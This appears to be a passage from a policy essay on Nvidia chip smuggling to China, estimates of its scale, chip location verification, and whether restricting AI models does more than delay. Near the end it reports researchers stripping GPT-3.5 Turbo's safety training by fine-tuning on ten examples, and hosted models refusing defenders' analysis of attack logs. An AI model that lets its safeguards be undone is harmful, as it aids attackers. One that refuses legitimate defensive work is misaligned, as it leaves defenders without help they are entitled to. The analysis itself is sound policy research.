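Inspections were meant to catch this. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the South-East Asian buyer. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers were already in China. They also say a recording from that December shows Sun and others swapping serial-number labels the night before Commerce Department inspectors visited.

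The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries should make smuggling harder, because anyone who wants to send servers to China through Kuala Lumpur now has to deceive BIS as well as the manufacturer. But smugglers can still name a different country as the destination, and buyers headquartered in the United States remain exempt.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The authorities have not determined what happened to the chips. Renting them to Chinese customers from Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres appeared lawful at the time, but sending them to China would not have been.

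American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, and that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling but was still looking into it, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

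On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. They include a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys American export law, and Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted a chip. A listing requires much less evidence than a conviction, and public reporting up to early December mentions no criminal charges against Megaspeed.

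### Estimates of the total

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers work from known cases. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from them. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would be roughly 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired for training that year.

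Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for a longer period. Its median estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

Epoch AI collected evidence from indictments and news investigations that points to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. The bottom of its range would therefore be right only if investigators and journalists had uncovered almost all of the diversion, which seems unlikely.

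Epoch AI also says that those 300,000 equal about a quarter of what China got from legal purchases and its own factories. That makes the legal and domestic supply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, from which the smuggled share follows:

smuggled share = smuggled ÷ (smuggled + 1.2 million)

| Epoch AI's estimate | H100-equivalents smuggled | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 19% |
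| Median | 660,000 | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 57% |

Even the low figure, nearly a fifth of China's total, is far from a small leak.

Trade statistics offer a partial check that doesn't rely on court cases. A September analysis by Epoch AI, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion would pay for roughly 85,000 H100s at the price in Lui's purchase order, assuming eight per server. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap. But the gap also leaves out other transit countries and any goods that nobody declared to Chinese customs.

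The Gatekeeper, Super Micro and Earthmade cases add up to about $970 million. At Lui's price, that would buy around 28,000 H100s, or 4 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate. The comparison is rough because some defendants dealt in newer chips and some of the Gatekeeper chips were never exported. Still, the prosecutions probably cover only a small fraction of the trade.

### China's own chips and the legal trade

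According to Epoch AI, Nvidia lawfully delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, while Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, reportedly produced 200,000 of its Ascend 910B. Huawei was aiming for 400,000 910-series chips. Most of the Nvidia chips were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to stay within US export limits.

Legal sales of weakened chips were therefore the largest source of supply that year by number, well ahead of both Huawei and smuggling. But an H20 has much less computing power than a smuggled H100, so smuggled chips make up a larger share of China's computing power than of its chips.

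The legal trade then shrank. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and later allowed them again, but Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy them. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from the H20s it sold after the ban, Lianhe Zaobao reports. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they would add almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled through 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

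### Who uses the chips

Smugglers have good reason to hide their customers, so few are publicly known. According to CyberScoop, Hsu said in his plea agreement that he had sold to Chinese businesses. Prosecutors allege that Lui sold to the Chinese government. CNBC identified the satellite company Chang Guang, which trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800s, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. But Nvidia could lawfully sell that chip to China until 2023, and it is unclear when these 16 were bought.

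BIS approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. None of the known buyers of licensed or smuggled chips is a private individual. In most of the smuggling cases, the smallest unit is a server that costs as much as a house, while a hobbyist can pay a host a few dollars to use a large model. The criminals in these cases sell the chips, and no criminal gangs appear as users.

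### What holds the trade back

In 2025, while Nvidia was asking for permission to sell to China, Huang told reporters there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He pointed out that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons (cited in Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). That weight makes a complete system hard to smuggle, but the smugglers in these cases dealt in individual servers and loose chips, which travel as ordinary freight.

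Electricity limits where smuggled chips can be used more than how many can be smuggled in. If each of the 2,107 servers in the Super Micro count had held eight H200s, the chips alone would have drawn about 12 megawatts, so the buyer would have needed a proper data centre. Large Chinese companies have such data centres, as well as engineers who can maintain the servers without Nvidia, which refuses to service smuggled hardware.

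High prices do more to limit purchases. By late October, sellers in China were offering servers with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, for more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. A company paying several times the American price gets far fewer chips for its money.

The same premium attracts smugglers. Even at April's smaller premium of about $450,000 per B300 server, the 74 servers that Taiwanese prosecutors say reached China would have brought in an extra $33 million before expenses. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* quotes a statement in which Nvidia calls smuggling "a losing proposition". That may well be true for the people now in court, but the price suggests that others still expect to profit.

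### Enforcement and Nvidia's defence

BIS polices a trade worth billions with a small staff. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes the bureau as running on "a fraction of the money". In June, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology appeared to have reached China, and called for clearer rules and tighter enforcement.

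A lack of money doesn't explain every delay. Adding a company to the Entity List depends more on a decision than on funding, yet the Commerce Department had added no one for more than a year before the Megaspeed listings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that the department had not yet listed Megaspeed. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

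Huang conceded at the December hearing that smugglers get computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted anything and put the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". The cases partly support him, since most of the alleged diversions happened after a server maker had sold the finished machine, but they don't explain why he was so sure a year earlier that there was no diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded him that he had also claimed Nvidia tracked every chip.

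Nvidia has created a chief compliance officer position and a board committee on export controls. It is also introducing Fleet Intelligence, software meant to help it detect chip diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

### Asking a chip where it is

American officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some chip shipments, which show where a box went only until someone finds them. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Congress had not passed it by early December.

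One way to do this relies on the speed of light, much as satellite navigation does. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light,

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the trusted computer is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in southern Malaysia. If the answer comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. Someone trying to cheat can delay an answer but can't speed it up. A slow answer proves less, because the network may be busy, so inspectors would have to follow up on chips that never answer quickly.

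This would have made the alleged trick with the dummy servers much harder, because an empty case can't sign anything. It wouldn't recover chips that are already in China, and smugglers could disconnect a chip or try to extract its key. It also wouldn't reveal who is using a chip, so one that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every time.

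## Do controls do more than delay? The argument premise by premise

A control on chips can leak for years and still leave excluded buyers short of computing power. Controls on models are more brittle, and many people conclude that they can only buy time. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.
2. If several developers can build a capability and many organisations hold copies, a copy or an equivalent will eventually become public.
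3. The computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, so more and more groups can build it themselves.
4. Restriction can therefore delay general availability but can't prevent it.
5. Delay is worth its cost only if somebody uses it.

This argument is strong for any fixed capability, such as writing an exploit for a known browser flaw. It is weaker for the lead that the best model gives its owner, which can matter even if it lasts only months.

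### Public copies and equivalents

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. Barnett considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

Deletion is also hard to prove. During training, a developer spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so even an honest company might be unable to show a rival government that it had deleted them all. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before a model is trained. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but the finished model can run on a few.

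A public copy of a model loses value as better models appear, but it loses much less for an attacker whose target still runs software as old as the model.

The premise that an equivalent will appear is a forecast. A leak becomes more likely as more parties hold the model, and rivals can also catch up without a leak. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

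But an equivalent becomes public only if one of those organisations publishes it or loses control of it. The Chinese companies behind most of the strongest open-weight models could stop publishing, and American developers have already become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023).

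Developers may never openly release some capabilities, especially ones that depend on data nobody else has. If a company trained a model on its own unpublished laboratory results, cheaper chips alone would not let outsiders reproduce it. But a government that relies on capabilities staying unreleased needs every capable developer to hold back indefinitely, and the number of capable developers grows as training gets cheaper.

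### What happens when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given amount of money spent on training. Money buys operations, and operations produce performance:

performance = A(H(money))

H is the number of operations the money buys, which depends on hardware. A is the performance those operations produce, which depends on algorithms. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less and more groups can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given sum also now buys more performance, so the largest developers can build more capable models. This is the performance effect.

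If a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, then as efficiency improves, the large developer reaches a given capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual does, the large developer is well past it. The gap closes only where performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so their leading developers have almost nothing left to gain.

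Recent growth rates give a sense of scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses yearly factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for better algorithms. A leading developer benefits from all three, and so gets about 11 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) each year. A group whose budget stays the same gets only 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times as much. If it has a thousandth of the leader's budget, it can afford to train today's leading model after

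log(1,000) ÷ log(4.5) = 4.6 years

By then, if these trends continued, the small group would have reached the level of today's leader. But the leader would be spending 67 times as much as today and training with about 67,000 times the small group's effective compute, a wider gap than today's.

The factor for algorithms is the least certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6.

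The highest of the main estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, by comparing how much compute successive models from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach the same benchmark score. This measures how fast followers catch up, which may be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on a stronger model's answers. One reader objected that the method was unreliable, and the results for individual score levels do range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The post's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with a range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

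The small group's wait depends heavily on which estimate is right. These figures keep the factor of 1.5 for hardware:

| Yearly fall in training compute needed | Wait for a group with a thousandth of the leader's budget |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 6.3 years |
| 3-fold (*From AGI to ASI*) | 4.6 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.6 years |
| 50-fold (top of Epoch AI's range) | 1.6 years |

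Small groups may have to wait longer than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more in larger training runs. In one comparison from that paper, which Epoch AI reproduces, a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiments were small, so the conclusion about large models relies on extrapolation.

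Distillation can shorten the wait. Epoch AI cites an early case in which a student model kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. Some of the fall in required compute therefore depends on access to a stronger model's answers, and a host that protects those answers may slow that fall.

People who can download a finished model don't have to train one, so they care more about what it costs to run. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford report that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

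### What a temporary lead can achieve

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes fixed-capability targets from frontier targets. Stopping novices from getting help to make smallpox is a fixed-capability target, and she explains that it gets harder every year, whereas a government that wants to limit who can build the best model can concentrate on the few developers with enormous data centres.

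A lead matters most in direct competition. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a tiny speed advantage can decide who profits. Computer network defenders and attackers compete in a similar way, since each side wants to find a flaw first.

Scarce compute also limits how many copies of a model someone can run. In July, Transformer reported leaked comments in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. OpenAI was planning to run an automated research assistant on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. Even if DeepSeek downloaded or stole an equally good research model, it could run far fewer copies than OpenAI.

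Three years could be decisive if AI systems start to improve AI research itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models a company whose AI systems do a growing share of its research, to find when progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of all simulations, in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

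Fast efficiency progress brings any fixed capability within reach of small groups sooner, which weakens controls meant to keep it from them. It also makes a short lead in AI research more likely to become a lasting one, which strengthens the case for controls that protect a lead. This possibility is the best reason to doubt that controls only delay. However, Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could stop the acceleration.

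Safeguards can also prevent some misuse, not just delay it. A person with a passing wish to cause harm may give up when a hosted model refuses, even though a less restrictive model is available for download. How often this happens is unclear. Hosting also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards survive, because many providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents.

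### Is unused delay worthless?

Delay has some value even if nobody prepares. Suppose a model would lead to 100 successful attacks a year once it became public. A six-month delay would prevent 50 attacks. If defenders also used those six months to make a fifth of later attacks fail, they would prevent another 20 every year. After two and a half years, the preparation would have prevented as many attacks as the delay did.

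Delay therefore has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare, but preparation can account for most of that value. Restriction also does harm while it lasts, because researchers, small companies and defenders go without the model for the same six months. If the model would have helped defenders stop more than 50 attacks in that time, the delay was a mistake.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

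In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for non-proliferation to keep terrorists and small hostile states from getting models that could help make biological weapons or shut down a power grid. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium by licensing sales, tracking resales, inspecting data centres, and having chips disable themselves if moved to an unauthorised country. AI companies would guard their models' weights and block malicious requests.

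Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect companies to keep model weights from the most capable states. They write that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that forcing them out would damage the companies more than it protected them. They think publicly releasing a model that could help make such weapons is potentially far more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, which has its own reasons to keep the model from terrorists. Washington and Moscow cooperated to secure nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Washington and Beijing could cooperate over AI chips for the same reason.

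The case for controls is strongest with weapons that could kill millions of people in one attack. A barrier that stopped most groups from getting them would be very valuable, even if it eventually failed.

Toner objects that the comparison with uranium breaks down as training gets cheaper. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors who began by watching enrichment plants would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although uranium gave inspectors a physical bottleneck.

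Barnett answers Toner's objection by proposing that governments prohibit training runs above a certain size, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The research restrictions aim to stop the required amount of computing power from shrinking. This plan might work if the main powers agreed and could check on each other, but its drawback is that governments would have to police what researchers study. Barnett suggests, for example, tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work.

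### Preparing during the delay

Toner proposes that governments treat the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer". During this time, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, prepare to expand vaccine production quickly, and help operators of power grids and water systems improve their security. Toner supports limited delays that lengthen this period, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while, but rejects trying to contain them indefinitely.

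Bernardi and colleagues describe three points at which people can intervene once attackers have a capability. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, so that fewer emails arrive (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise the emails and restrict who can open sensitive files, so that fewer attacks succeed (defence). It can plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

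The main difficulty is time, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months. That is far less time than a hospital needs to replace its old computers or a government needs to build a vaccine factory. Toner concedes that preparation may fail if several new threats arrive within a few years. Better models also may not help defenders enough. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

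Governments can, however, act before a capability appears. Toner starts the buffer when experts can clearly forecast a capability, and judged in 2025 that it had already begun for models able to help novices make known pathogens. Acting on forecasts can give a government years instead of months to prepare, but it risks spending money on threats that never arrive.

### Open release as defence

A restricted programme can include only the defenders its owner knows about. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, but volunteers and small companies maintain much of the software everybody depends on. They know their own code better than a large security team does, and many have no other way to get a comparable model.

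Safeguards on hosted models can also hinder defenders, which is why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that the company's team wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial hosted models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. Running GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines also kept the evidence inside the company.

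This is good evidence that hosted safeguards can block defenders, but it comes from one incident, and nobody has measured how often such blocking happens. The incident also doesn't show that weights have to be public. Commey suggests that a provider could offer an emergency mode to identified responders, or that operators of critical systems could keep a vetted model on their own machines.

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that restriction without a supervised alternative sends users to places where nobody can watch them. It cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey covers employers' rules, so it is weak evidence about government controls, but it suggests that people will ignore a ban on a tool they find useful.

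### A model of who gets delayed

Commey's paper turns the dispute between restriction and release into a calculation. A developer whose model is useful for both attack and defence can offer hosted access only, give selected defenders a copy before releasing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

The outcome depends on three groups. Sophisticated attackers can steal or distil a model, or use a foreign one. Defenders have fewer of these options. Opportunistic attackers use only what is easy to get.

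Commey assumes that a group without access has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute at any moment. If group i finds substitutes at a rate of λᵢ per year, its average wait is 1/λᵢ years, and its chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λᵢt). If the capability is worth qᵢ to the group, then

expected gain from immediate release, at time t = qᵢ × e^(−λᵢt)

A group that will soon find a substitute anyway gains little from release and loses little from withholding. Commey's baseline rates give a case in which withholding delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers, and another of the paper's examples gives the reverse. Both rows assume that the capability is worth 1 to each group:

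| | Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Attackers' gain after one year | Defenders' gain after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Reverse case | 5 years | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |

At the baseline rates, withholding delays defenders about four and a half months longer than attackers, and release helps defenders more. In the reverse case, most defenders would soon have a substitute anyway, so release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' capability as to defenders'.

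Release can help attackers more than defenders, even when attackers find substitutes faster, if the capability is much more useful for attack. Suppose attackers find a substitute in six months on average and defenders in two years, but the capability is five times as useful for attack. After one year, release has still added slightly more to the attackers (0.68) than to the defenders (0.61). Release also gives opportunistic attackers almost the full benefit of the capability, because they hardly ever find substitutes on their own.

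Early access for defenders helps only if they put the model to work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts w years, the chance of success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)w))

At Commey's baseline rates (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95), a six-month head start succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. A two-week head start, which is how long Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, succeeds about 9 per cent of the time.

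To rank the four policies, Commey adds the benefits of wider use, the harm from opportunistic attackers and a one-time penalty for irreversible releases. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards ranked first in 43.6 per cent, early access for defenders followed by release in 31.3 per cent, hosted access only in 18.3 per cent, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. Hosted access did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

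Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities. The share for hosted access fell to 7.7 per cent with narrower ranges and rose to 32.3 per cent with wider ones. Nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders wait for a substitute.

Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. That is reasonable for theft, but an open release by another developer reaches both sides at once. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, a hospital and an extortion gang could download them at the same time. The outcome then depends on who can start using the model first, and a hospital is likely to be slower than a gang. In an extension that includes such delays, Commey found that immediate release with safeguards beat early access only if defenders started using the model before sophisticated attackers did.
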